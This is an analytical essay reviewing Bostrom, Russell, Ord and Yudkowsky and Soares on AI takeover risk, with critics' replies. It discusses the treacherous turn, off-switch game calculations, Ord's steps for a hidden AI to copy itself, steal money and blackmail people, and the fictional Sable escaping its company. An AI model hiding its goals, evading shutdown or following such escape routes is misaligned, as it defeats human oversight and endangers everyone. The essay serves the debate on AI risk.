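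Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's version of Omohundro's drives. He argued that agents with very different final goals would have reason to preserve themselves, keep their goals, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. The machine in his 2002 paper that turned the solar system into a calculating device was acquiring resources to achieve its final goal.

Bostrom argued that testing might not expose a machine like this, because an AI with bad goals would cooperate while it was weak to avoid being switched off, then rebel once it was strong enough. He called this the treacherous turn. Suppose the machine values taking over at 100, continuing to work for people at 10, and being switched off at 0. A rebellion with a 5% chance of success is worth only 5, so the machine keeps working. It rebels once its chance of success passes 10%, and until then its record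 may be spotless. Bostrom imagined years in which smarter machines kept proving safer, so that people became most confident just before the turn.

A treacherous turn can work only if the machine already has a lasting goal that conflicts with people's wishes, understands that they are testing it, and judges its chances of success well. A machine that acted because it thought its chances were 15% when they were really 1% would probably fail and give people a warning. The treacherous turn is therefore most dangerous if machines become good at strategy before any of them makes that mistake.

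### Limiting the machine or shaping its motives

Bostrom divided methods of control into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape what it tries to do. Good and Vinge had already argued about methods of the first kind, which include confining the machine, weakening it, rewarding it for cooperating, and installing tripwires that shut it down when it does something suspicious. Bostrom thought such measures could be useful for a while, particularly during development, but he did not expect them to control a superintelligence permanently.

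For shaping motives, he considered four approaches:

- writing the goal or the rules down explicitly
- giving the machine modest ambitions, such as answering questions with as little effect on the world as possible
- telling it how to work out what it should value, as in Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition
- starting with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a person's, and making it more intelligent

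Each approach has an obvious difficulty. Rules have loopholes, so a machine told to make people smile could paralyse their faces. Nobody has precisely defined a small effect on the world. A method for working out values has to be right the first time. A decent person may not stay decent after becoming a thousand times more intelligent. Bostrom considered the problem unsolved. He dedicated the book to a sparrow in a fable who wants to learn how to tame owls before the flock brings home an owl's egg.

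### The scenario

Bostrom described a takeover in four stages. In the first, programmers do most of the work on a seed AI. In the second, the AI becomes better at designing AI than they are, and its abilities rise quickly. In the third, it makes plans that conflict with theirs and hides the conflict while it gathers the means to carry out its plans. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly, and people can no longer stop it.

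Each stage relies on one of the book's arguments. The second needs recalcitrance to stay low, the third is the treacherous turn, and the fourth requires a decisive strategic advantage. If the second stage took 13 years, rivals and governments would be present for the third and fourth.

A takeover might not need every stage. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* imagined a trading program with no general intelligence that invests so that many powerful firms get richer while it runs and would be ruined if it were stopped. The program would not have to deceive anyone for long, because the people best placed to stop it would lose the most by doing so, much as in Good's 1970 story.

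### Reception

*Superintelligence* reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books in August 2014. That month Elon Musk recommended it and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended it, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute funded 37 teams that summer. In December Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI, one of the companies now competing to build the kind of AI Bostrom had warned about.

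Reviewers were more reserved. Clive Cookson of the *Financial Times* found some of the writing opaque but thought Bostrom had shown that society should start thinking about how to give machines good values. Caspar Henderson pointed out in the *Guardian* that even the most sophisticated existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense, though he thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility of superintelligence. *The Economist* complained that the book built speculation on conjecture but still considered it valuable.

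The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a more specific criticism, which the reading group discussed in *Superintelligence 8*. He questioned the premise that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small change in the brain made humans dominant. Davis replied that much larger changes earlier in evolution had brought no such dominance, and suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. But elephants cannot write, invent or pass on plans, and a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition would be better than us at all of these. Davis's objection is therefore more damaging to the claim that a small lead in intelligence would be enough for dominance.

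### Objections to the sudden leap

In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), Hanson again disputed the premise that one project gets far ahead. He accepted that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people, but he could not accept that a single machine, built with a tiny share of the world's resources, could go from losing to an ordinary person to defeating everyone within weeks. He saw intelligence as an average of many abilities, and thought that improving them all takes many separate innovations.

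Paul Christiano put rough numbers on a similar doubt in Grace's discussion. A team with a budget of a billion dollars that became 10,000 times as productive would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. Another reader replied that a team doesn't need to match the whole economy if it takes over the right part of it, and Christiano agreed that a very fast and surprising jump could give someone a decisive advantage. Budgets have also grown, and a project that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to match the output of Christiano's hypothetical team after its 10,000-fold gain.

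Later developments have supported Yudkowsky's view of the nature of intelligence more than his view of who would have it. One general training method produced systems that write, program and do mathematics, without a separate invention for each skill. But the method required enormous amounts of data and hardware, and several companies learned to use it at about the same time, as Hanson would have expected.

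In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenged the premise that self-improvement accelerates. He argued that such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. He noted that good ideas get harder to find, citing economists' estimate that doubling the density of computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The slowest part of a process can also limit its speed. If experiments take up a quarter of a research project's time and nobody can speed them up, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only four times as fast.

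The point about bottlenecks is strong. The one about chips is weaker, because density doubled about 20 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. Progress would have accelerated if every doubling had also doubled the research effort, but denser chips don't produce more chip designers. An AI that can do research might change this, depending on how much useful research each gain in capability adds. Neither Bostrom nor Thorstad measured that.

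Ben Garfinkel, who worked at Bostrom's institute, criticised the classic arguments in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, for assuming a sudden leap from unimpressive systems to an overwhelming one. If progress is gradual, he argued, weaker systems will deceive people clumsily and pursue the wrong goals in small ways, and developers will have time and a commercial reason to fix them. He also doubted that engineers would make a machine highly capable before worrying about its goals, since they usually shape a system's abilities and behaviour together.

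A defender of Bostrom can answer that developers may fix only the faults they can see. Training that punishes every deception people detect could leave the kinds they don't, and a capable machine would have reason to keep its deception undetected, by the same calculation that leads to the treacherous turn. This reply does not assume a sudden leap, but it does assume that some systems have hidden goals that survive years of correction, which is harder to take for granted than a single unlucky design.

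### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence by assuming that a machine's basic desires were random and asking what a rational agent would then tend to choose. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance, and prefer choices that keep more options open later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

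A small example explains the tendency to keep options open. A machine can go through one door that leads to a single outcome, or another that leads to a room where it can choose among three. If it values the four outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. With 999 outcomes behind the second door, it would choose the first only once in a thousand times. Being switched off resembles the first door, so the argument that a machine would avoid it is stronger when the machine cares about, and can reach, many different futures. The argument is weaker for a machine that cares only about finishing today's translation, because it has few such futures.

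Developers don't choose goals at random either. This reduces the risk if they can deliberately give a machine limited goals, but it may increase the risk if customers pay most for systems that pursue large, open-ended projects for months. Resources and continued operation help with nearly all such projects. Gallow's result weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default for any superintelligence, but it doesn't show what goals commercial systems will have.

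### Is anyone far ahead in 2026?

Bostrom's premise about a single leader is now partly testable. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together at the front.

This looks much more like Hanson's world than a lone project in a basement. However, Raschka's figure covers only released models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. The gap is also wider in some skills that would matter in a takeover. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in cyber skills at twice Raschka's figure or slightly more.

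Small gaps can also grow. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Algorithms leak more easily than data centres, which helps followers, but a company that keeps an algorithm secret can pull ahead without building anything its rivals can see. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company with a three-month lead has algorithms about 1.6 times (6^0.25) as efficient as its followers'. If AI researchers made progress ten times as fast and followers still took three months to catch up, the ratio would be about 88 (6^2.5). If followers also caught up ten times as fast, the ratio would still be about 1.6.

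Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a follower cannot copy a leader's computing power in three months. Bostrom's one-year example leaves little margin. If the lead were three months instead of six, the leader would reach strong superintelligence just as its rival reached the crossover, and the rival would reach strong superintelligence three months later.

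## Human Compatible and The Precipice: the argument restated for machine learning

Many critics of *Superintelligence* attacked the idea of a sudden leap, in which one machine becomes unstoppable before anyone can react. Popular versions of the argument also relied on this leap. *Our Final Invention* (2013), by the documentary maker James Barrat, opens with a machine that takes two days to make itself a thousand times as intelligent as any person. Two later books kept the worry about losing control but relied much less on assumptions about speed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the fault lies in how engineers define AI. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that a machine trained with rewards could take control by methods that human criminals already use.

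### Russell and the fixed objective

Critics could not easily dismiss Russell as an outsider, because he and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook that more than 1,300 universities use to teach AI. Its first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell thought this might be the most important question facing humanity. He compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to say they would arrive in 30 to 50 years.

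Russell traced the risk to how researchers define machine intelligence, as the extent to which a machine's actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so engineers supply one and the machine optimizes it. Russell called this the standard model, and pointed out that economists, statisticians and the designers of autopilots work in much the same way. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had seen the danger in 1960, after a program learned to play checkers better than its creator. He warned that if people cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to check beforehand that its goal is the one they want.

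For decades, giving a machine the wrong objective did little harm because engineers could switch it off and correct the mistake. A review by AI and Faith quotes Russell's view that the standard model works only if the objective is complete and correct or people can easily reset the machine. But a capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent the reset. Omohundro made this point with his chess robot, and Russell put it as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in slides from the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017).

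Russell thought social media had already given a foretaste of the problem. Companies built algorithms to maximize clicks. An algorithm can do this by showing people what they like or by making them more predictable, and people with extreme views tend to be more predictable. Russell blamed such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. Researchers still dispute how much these algorithms changed anyone's politics, so he probably blamed them for too much. But the example shows how a fairly simple program could do harm on a large scale just by pursuing the objective it was given.

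This argument does not depend on how fast machines improve. Russell thought superhuman AI still needed several breakthroughs and was quite unlikely within a few years, but he also warned against relying on that. He gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who told an audience on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next day, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction.

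Russell proposed replacing the standard model with three principles, which also appear in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019):

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as well as it can.
2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them from human behaviour.

Yudkowsky had similarly proposed in 2001 that a Friendly AI should treat its programmers' corrections as evidence. Russell and his colleagues expressed the idea mathematically.

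### Why an uncertain machine would ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a game between a robot and a person. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the person about the plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it continue or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, but it doesn't know how much she would like the plan.

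Russell's book gives an example, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 40% chance that the booking would be bad for Alice and she refuses. Otherwise she accepts, and the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth

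0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The robot does better by asking, and the whole improvement comes from the bad bookings that Alice prevents. For any plan that the robot would otherwise carry out,

gain from asking = chance that the plan does harm × average harm if it does

In this case the gain is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Now suppose the robot is more confident in the booking and thinks it is worth between −10 and 90. Booking immediately is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5. The gain falls to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, but the robot still has a reason to ask and to leave its off switch alone.

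A robot that is certain of its objective has no such reason. If it is sure the booking is worth exactly 40, it sees no chance of harm and gains nothing by asking. If Alice might refuse by mistake, asking could lose the booking, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. It would do this even if its objective were wrong, because it doesn't treat her refusal as evidence about what she wants.

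### When asking stops paying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an example in which the robot should not defer. If a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child a big red off switch. The robot's reason to defer depends on how uncertain it is and how often the person makes mistakes.

Neth calculated how many mistakes the confident robot would tolerate. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with the same small probability whatever the hotel is worth to her. Asking then stops paying once she errs more than about 1.2% of the time. The same method gives limits for the other robots:

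| What the robot thinks the booking is worth | Value of booking immediately | Value of asking if Alice never errs | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Neth's Alice is as likely to be wrong about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. Suppose Alice has a 27% chance of wrongly refusing a hotel worth 5 to her, but only about a one in 3,000 chance of wrongly refusing one worth 40. If her chance of error falls smoothly between these points, and she wrongly accepts bad hotels in the same pattern, she errs about 6% of the time over the confident robot's whole range. That is about five times Neth's limit, but asking her is still worth about 40.2, slightly more than booking immediately.

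So the kind of mistakes people make matters as well as the number. Mistakes about trivial things do little damage to the argument. But people also lie about what they want, deceive themselves, and fail to understand dangers, and these mistakes don't reliably become rarer as the stakes rise.

The robot's prior, meaning its initial beliefs, can also be wrong. Suppose bookings are really worth between −40 and 60 to people like Alice, but the designers built the robot to assume −10 to 90. If Alice errs 5% of the time, a robot with the correct prior asks her and gets 16.7 on average. The robot with the wrong prior is uncertain about her preferences, as Russell wanted, but not uncertain enough to ask, so it books and gets 10 on average.

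Other conditions matter too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that Alice's answer is the robot's only source of information in their game. If it had other sources, it might disable its switch, find out what she wants another way, and then decide for itself. Neth added that a robot might have an incentive to change her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information altogether, since the information could mislead it.

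Designers could make the robot so uncertain that it always asks, but then it would have little idea which plans were worth suggesting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows as the robot has more options. Companies that sell such robots would therefore have some incentive to make them more confident, much as Vinge expected competition to favour machines without built-in rules.

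### Is deference worth having without a guarantee?

Russell wanted machines that are provably beneficial. Neth mainly objects that the proof relies on assumptions real machines may not satisfy. The approach was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. But once people can give misleading answers, designers have to specify the machine's prior correctly, which may be just as hard. Neth adapted another of Russell's examples, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and slightly doubtful about human answers, it goes ahead without asking.

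One reply is that a robot should sometimes overrule people, as the toddler's car should. Neth accepted that this can be reasonable if the robot's prior is sensible, but said it can look very bad if the prior is strange. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) offers a more useful defence. It proves that if the human sometimes reasons badly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if the robot is uncertain, although uncertainty isn't enough in that model. This gives engineers a reason to avoid fixed objectives, as Russell argued, but doesn't show that they can rely on the uncertain machines he proposed.

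Neth also noted that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a robot weighing expected values. Even a correct theorem about such robots might not apply to the systems companies build.

A machine that always defers to humans could still help someone take over the world. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) begins with a story about a company team that builds a superintelligence and keeps it confined and under control throughout. On the team's instructions, it earns money online, then makes films and runs news channels that gradually change people's politics, until the team governs the world. Tegmark then described a dozen possible futures and asked readers which they would prefer, while Russell concentrated on keeping machines under human control.

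### Ord's route to a takeover

In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from *The Precipice* published in Nautilus, Ord started from the methods AI researchers were using at the time. He described a system that combines deep learning, which uses large neural networks, with reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards. He argued that nobody can write human values down as a reward, and nobody is close to being able to infer them fully from behaviour, so any attempt in the near future would produce a flawed copy. In his account, a sufficiently intelligent system would then try to avoid shutdown, because that would reduce its reward, and would hide this aim until people could no longer resist.

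Many people assume that a machine would need robots to seize power. Ord answered that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan did it with words, by persuading others to fight for them. He described one way that a system connected to the internet might do something similar:

1. It hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers around the world.
2. It takes over millions more computers to gain processing power.
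3. It steals money from bank accounts on those computers.
4. It uses the money, along with blackmail and propaganda, to get people to work for it.

By this point the AI system would be as powerful as a well-resourced criminal organization and much harder to eliminate. For the final step, Ord suggested that it might improve its own intelligence, or instead run millions of cooperating copies, invent weapons, manipulate world leaders, or have its human helpers use weapons of mass destruction.

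As Ord pointed out, human criminals have already carried out each of the four steps, but they didn't have to hide copies of themselves that could carry on the work. A large AI model of 2026 needs specialized chips to run at a useful speed. A copy might sit undetected on a stolen home computer, but it couldn't do much there. The model would have to get into data centres or pay for time on them, which would give companies and governments a better chance of noticing it.

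### One in ten

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), he broke this into two parts:

50% (people build something smarter than humanity) × 20% (they then lose control of the future) = 10%

The 50% estimate matched Ord's own view and that of typical AI experts. In a 2016 survey, leading researchers gave an average 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. The 20% estimate relied more on judgement. Ord argued that people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult, so it was hard to be much more than 80% confident that they would succeed. In the same survey, half the researchers gave at least a 5% chance that the long-term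 result would be extremely bad.

He thought AI was the largest of the risks he considered:

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With other dangers included, he put the total at 1 in 6. This estimate assumes people will respond to the dangers. If they mostly kept ignoring them, he thought the total would be about 1 in 3.

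Ord's 1 in 10 is an estimate of existential catastrophe, which can happen without extinction. He thought an AI might keep people alive because they would be the most interesting thing it had access to. If people could never again decide their own future, he would still count that as an existential catastrophe, and would date it from the moment they lost the chance to prevent it.

Ord called his risk estimate subjective and accurate only to an order of magnitude. It could not be a measured frequency, because nobody can rerun the century many times and count the disasters. He described it as an average over many possible values. If he thought the true risk was equally likely to be 1% or 19%, for example, he would report 10%. New evidence could then move the estimate a long way without showing that it had been unreasonable.

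*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether such numbers imply more precision than the evidence allows, and points out that the real risk could be orders of magnitude lower. In the interview, Koehler raised the related objection that people should start from a low estimate when the evidence is weak. Ord replied that this may help scientists avoid false alarms but is not how a rational person forms beliefs. He saw no reason to start by assuming that humans would stay in charge if machines replaced them as the most intelligent beings, and suggested that the chance of losing control might reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

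That is a good answer to someone who demands proof before taking the risk seriously, but it does little to support the 20%. Multiplying the range of 5% to 95% by his 50% gives a total between 2.5% and 47.5%. Ord said that even 2% was "not all that different" from his own number and would warrant similar action. But at 0.1%, AI would be level with nuclear war and climate change on his list, and he would lose his main reason for ranking it first.

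Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) reached a similar figure by assigning probabilities to six premises. The result was about 5% by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022. The agreement only modestly supports Ord's estimate, since Carlsmith drew on much of the same literature, including Ord's book.

### After language models

In February 2024 Ord reviewed his estimates in a talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He said that none had changed much. On AI, he said that governments were taking the danger more seriously but that the largest technology companies had begun racing one another.

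The technology had also changed since Ord wrote *The Precipice*, when the leading systems were game-playing agents that had no information about human values. The language models that followed were trained on about a trillion words of human writing, much of it about how people treat and judge one another. They were not inherently agents, so the book's takeover scenario did not directly apply to them. The challenge was now to make machines care about ethics rather than to give them enough information about it. Bostrom's park-bench machine posed the same challenge.

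Ord also suggested that language models might level off near human ability because they learned from human text, though he acknowledged that new kinds of training could take them further. The best systems have since passed human experts in some fields. By November 2025, according to the summary of his interview in Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he thought reinforcement learning had made language models goal-seeking and sometimes deceptive. If so, the scenario in his book is relevant again, although these systems start with far more knowledge of human values than he had assumed.

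Ord's 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI by 2120 now looks too low, because in 2026 his median date for AI that could take over the world was 2038. If that chance were 95% and the chance of then losing control stayed at 20%, the total risk would be 19%. To keep the total at 10%, he would have to believe that the chance of losing control had fallen by about half, to between 10% and 11%.

### What the books kept from the older argument

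Neither book abandoned the argument that Bostrom had put together by 2005, but both changed the support for it:

| Step in Bostrom's argument | *Human Compatible* | *The Precipice* |
|---|---|---|
| The first superintelligence gets too far ahead to stop | Weakened: machines must surpass people, but not suddenly | Weakened: the machine gathers power in steps and may never improve itself |
| It pursues whatever goals its makers gave it | Kept for fixed objectives | Kept, though training supplies the goals |
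| Those goals are bad for people | Strengthened: people can rarely state an objective completely | Kept: training yields a flawed copy of human values |
| It resists correction and shutdown | Kept for machines that are certain, but not for uncertain ones | Kept |
| The result is permanent | Kept, with less emphasis | Kept, as part of what makes it an existential catastrophe |

Both authors dropped the requirement that the takeoff last only days or weeks. Ord still thought progress might be sudden, and named self-improvement as one possible cause, but his scenario works without it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said that AI systems improving AI probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, but he has continued to warn about a takeover.

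Without a sudden leap in AI capability, people would have more time to notice that something was wrong, so Russell and Ord need another explanation for why nobody stops it. Koehler raised a version of this objection with Ord in 2020, saying it was hard to believe people would bring about a disaster nobody wanted. Ord replied that the warnings will probably stay uncertain and that people will interpret them differently. Suppose three companies could build a dangerous system, and they put the chance of disaster at 50%, 20% and 2%. The first two may hold back, but the third goes ahead, so the most optimistic company makes the decision for everyone. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that one is badly overconfident. A government that could stop all three would remove this problem, but rival governments may disagree about the risk in the same way.

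## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025) and its critics

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments should stop the work immediately. They do not say when it might happen. A company that put the chance of disaster at 50% might well hold back, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even that estimate is far too optimistic. The book was published in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. Because the book is short and full of parables, MIRI put longer answers to common questions online, along with a draft treaty.

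### From training to extinction

Ordinary programmers write software line by line, so they can usually find the line that causes a fault. AI companies work differently. Their engineers write a training program, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the model's answers improve. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and researchers can only partly work out what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that companies grow their AI systems. When xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, no engineer could look up the responsible weights and delete them. (The example is less clean than it sounds, because xAI blamed some of the behaviour on written instructions, which it then removed.)

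Training rewards a model for finishing tasks. A model that tries another route when the first one fails will finish more tasks, so training favours persistence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this persistence "wanting", without meaning that the model has feelings. In the same way, a chess program acts as if it wants to win, whatever goes on inside it.

Most of the argument rests on the next claim, that training does not settle what a model will want once its circumstances change. The main evidence is human taste. Imagine an alien who watched evolution teach our ancestors to seek out food rich in energy. It might predict that people would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes. Instead they buy ice cream, and they also buy sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. For our ancestors, sweetness and energy nearly always came together, so a liking for sweetness worked as well as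 a liking for energy. The two came apart only when people became clever enough to make sweeteners. Contraception did the same to sex and children. (According to *And it was surprisingly good*, a post by someone who prepared the bear fat and ate it, the alien had a point.)

The same thing can happen in a computer. Suppose a model learns from a million conversations in which the answer that pleases the user is also the one that helps. The goals of pleasing the user and helping the user both fit the data, so training on the data doesn't favor helping over pleasing. Yudkowsky and Soares think that there are far more than two candidate goals, most too strange for anyone to name, and that a model is "vanishingly unlikely" to end up with the goals its makers wanted.

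A machine with strange goals might still leave people alone. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not, because almost any open-ended goal goes better with more energy and matter, and because people might build a second superintelligence that competes with the first. The obvious reply is that sparing us would cost very little. Yudkowsky had answered this in a 2024 essay. The Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so a machine that used the rest could leave us ours at a tiny cost. But Bernard Arnault, one of the richest people in the world, had about $170 billion, and

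170,000,000,000 × (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ $77

Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks. The comparison is convincing for a machine that cares nothing for people, but less so for one that cares slightly, since many rich people give away far more than that fraction of their money. Paul Christiano, who doubted in 2014 that one small team could outgrow the world, has argued that training on human data might leave a machine with at least a little concern for people.

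Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. They compare it to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far better than any human. Nobody can predict Stockfish's moves without playing as well as it does, but its victory is easy to predict. However, chess starts with equal forces, and a strong player who begins with an extra queen can beat Stockfish. Humanity would begin with all the armies and power stations. The comparison therefore holds only if the machine can gain such resources before people start to oppose it.

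They also argue that people get only one try. Engineers can test a space probe's parts on the ground, but they cannot retrieve it after launch, and many probes have failed for reasons that no test revealed. With a superintelligence, all the tests happen while the machine is too weak to take over, and the first real failure happens when it is strong enough. Ordinary testing gives limited assurance. If a model behaves well in 10,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000, but it could still fail about 300 times in a million actions. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, and no laboratory can give a machine a real opportunity to take over the world.

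Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt the development of more capable general AI everywhere. They suggest that inspectors monitor any group of chips above a threshold, which could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. The treaty would make it illegal to publish research on more efficient training methods. If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored every warning, other countries would have to be ready to destroy the data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares might allow narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

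### What Sable is meant to prove

The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI that a company sets to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable works out that it could get more of what it wants with fewer restrictions, and hides this from the company. It smuggles out a copy of itself, gets money and computers, and recruits people, many of whom don't know they are working for a machine. Eventually it causes a disease that only AI seems able to treat, so governments give it still more computing power. By the end it is superintelligent and no longer needs people. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a video from a careers charity, retells the story with some changes.

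Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to go this way, and they say a real superintelligence would find better moves than two human writers can. They tell the story for readers who cannot imagine how a program in a data centre could hurt anyone. One plausible route is enough for that purpose, and Sable's early steps are close to the ones Toby Ord described in 2020. But the story cannot show how likely any of it is, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose to have the company miss the warning signs, and another writer could have had an engineer notice them.

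### Since 2000

Yudkowsky's treaty would block the AI development that he did not want to obstruct in 2000. The book answers his old worry about rogue states partly by making the ban worldwide, but mainly by arguing that it no longer matters who builds superintelligence first, because a dictator's superintelligence would kill the dictator too.

Yudkowsky still expects one event to decide everything and the first superintelligence to have almost unlimited power over the physical world, but his view of what could go wrong with it has changed. Friendly AI was a plan for programmers to design the machine's goals well. In 2025, even a programmer who knew exactly which goals she wanted could not write them directly into the machine. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares add a claim about how engineers build AI today,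 which can be tested to some extent.

### The evolution analogy under attack

Reviewers disagreed about the book. Tom Whipple of *The Times* found its claims credible, hoped they were wrong and could see no way to avoid the outcome it predicted. Stephen Marche compared it in the *New York Times* to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker objected more usefully in *The Atlantic* that the authors had no evidence-based scientific case. Clara Collier, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine whose readers mostly take AI risk seriously, thought the book was less coherent than its authors' earlier work and said it left some premises unexplained.

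The researcher Quintin Pope had criticized the comparison with evolution in 2023, in response to an interview with Yudkowsky. He argued that evolution had no way to make our ancestors care directly about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. It could only reward things they did understand, such as food and sex. Human values, he argued, appear throughout a language model's training data, so training can reinforce a concern for them. In a short review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill added that developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce something that will pursue its intended goals in unfamiliar conditions. He noted that they can also test a model in unusual situations, examine its internal workings and train it again.

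MIRI usually answers the first point by saying that understanding a value is different from caring about it. Plenty of biologists understand genetic fitness and use contraception anyway. The reply is fair, but those biologists acquired their desires before they heard of fitness, while a model learns about human values and develops its behaviour in the same training. The book's defenders can answer MacAskill as Bostrom's defenders can answer Garfinkel, by pointing to faults that developers never see. If that reply is right, the outcome depends on how good developers are at finding faults, which the ice cream example cannot show.

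The analogy also leaves out how much human desires still promote reproduction. Most people love their children, and there are over eight billion of us. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that people have had modern technology for only a few generations, and that people who could redesign their own biology might drift much further from anything evolution selected for. Either way, the analogy shows that this kind of failure has happened at least once, but it gives little idea of how often to expect it.

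Robin Hanson, who in 2008 had debated Yudkowsky about sudden leaps, thought the book's argument would apply to far too much. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) summarizes the book's main claim as being that you can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want outside that training. Hanson replied that our own descendants will also live in conditions that evolution never prepared them for, and they may want things we would find worthless. If strange values make the future worthless, he argued, then almost any lasting change does. One answer is that descendants inherit human brains and grow up among people, so they would probably differ from us much less than a machine would. Hanson's objection still has some force against the view that every departure from present values is a total loss.

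The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned how human a safe AI's motives need to be. People can trust an accountant whose hobbies baffle them, as long as he doesn't steal. An AI with alien tastes might be safe if it reliably turned down chances to take power, and developers might find that restraint easier to train than a complete set of human values. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the restraint would hold in an AI clever enough to get around it. Their argument that AI would cause human extinction therefore requires the AI's goals to be both strange and strong enough to override everything else it has learned.

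### How sure can anyone be?

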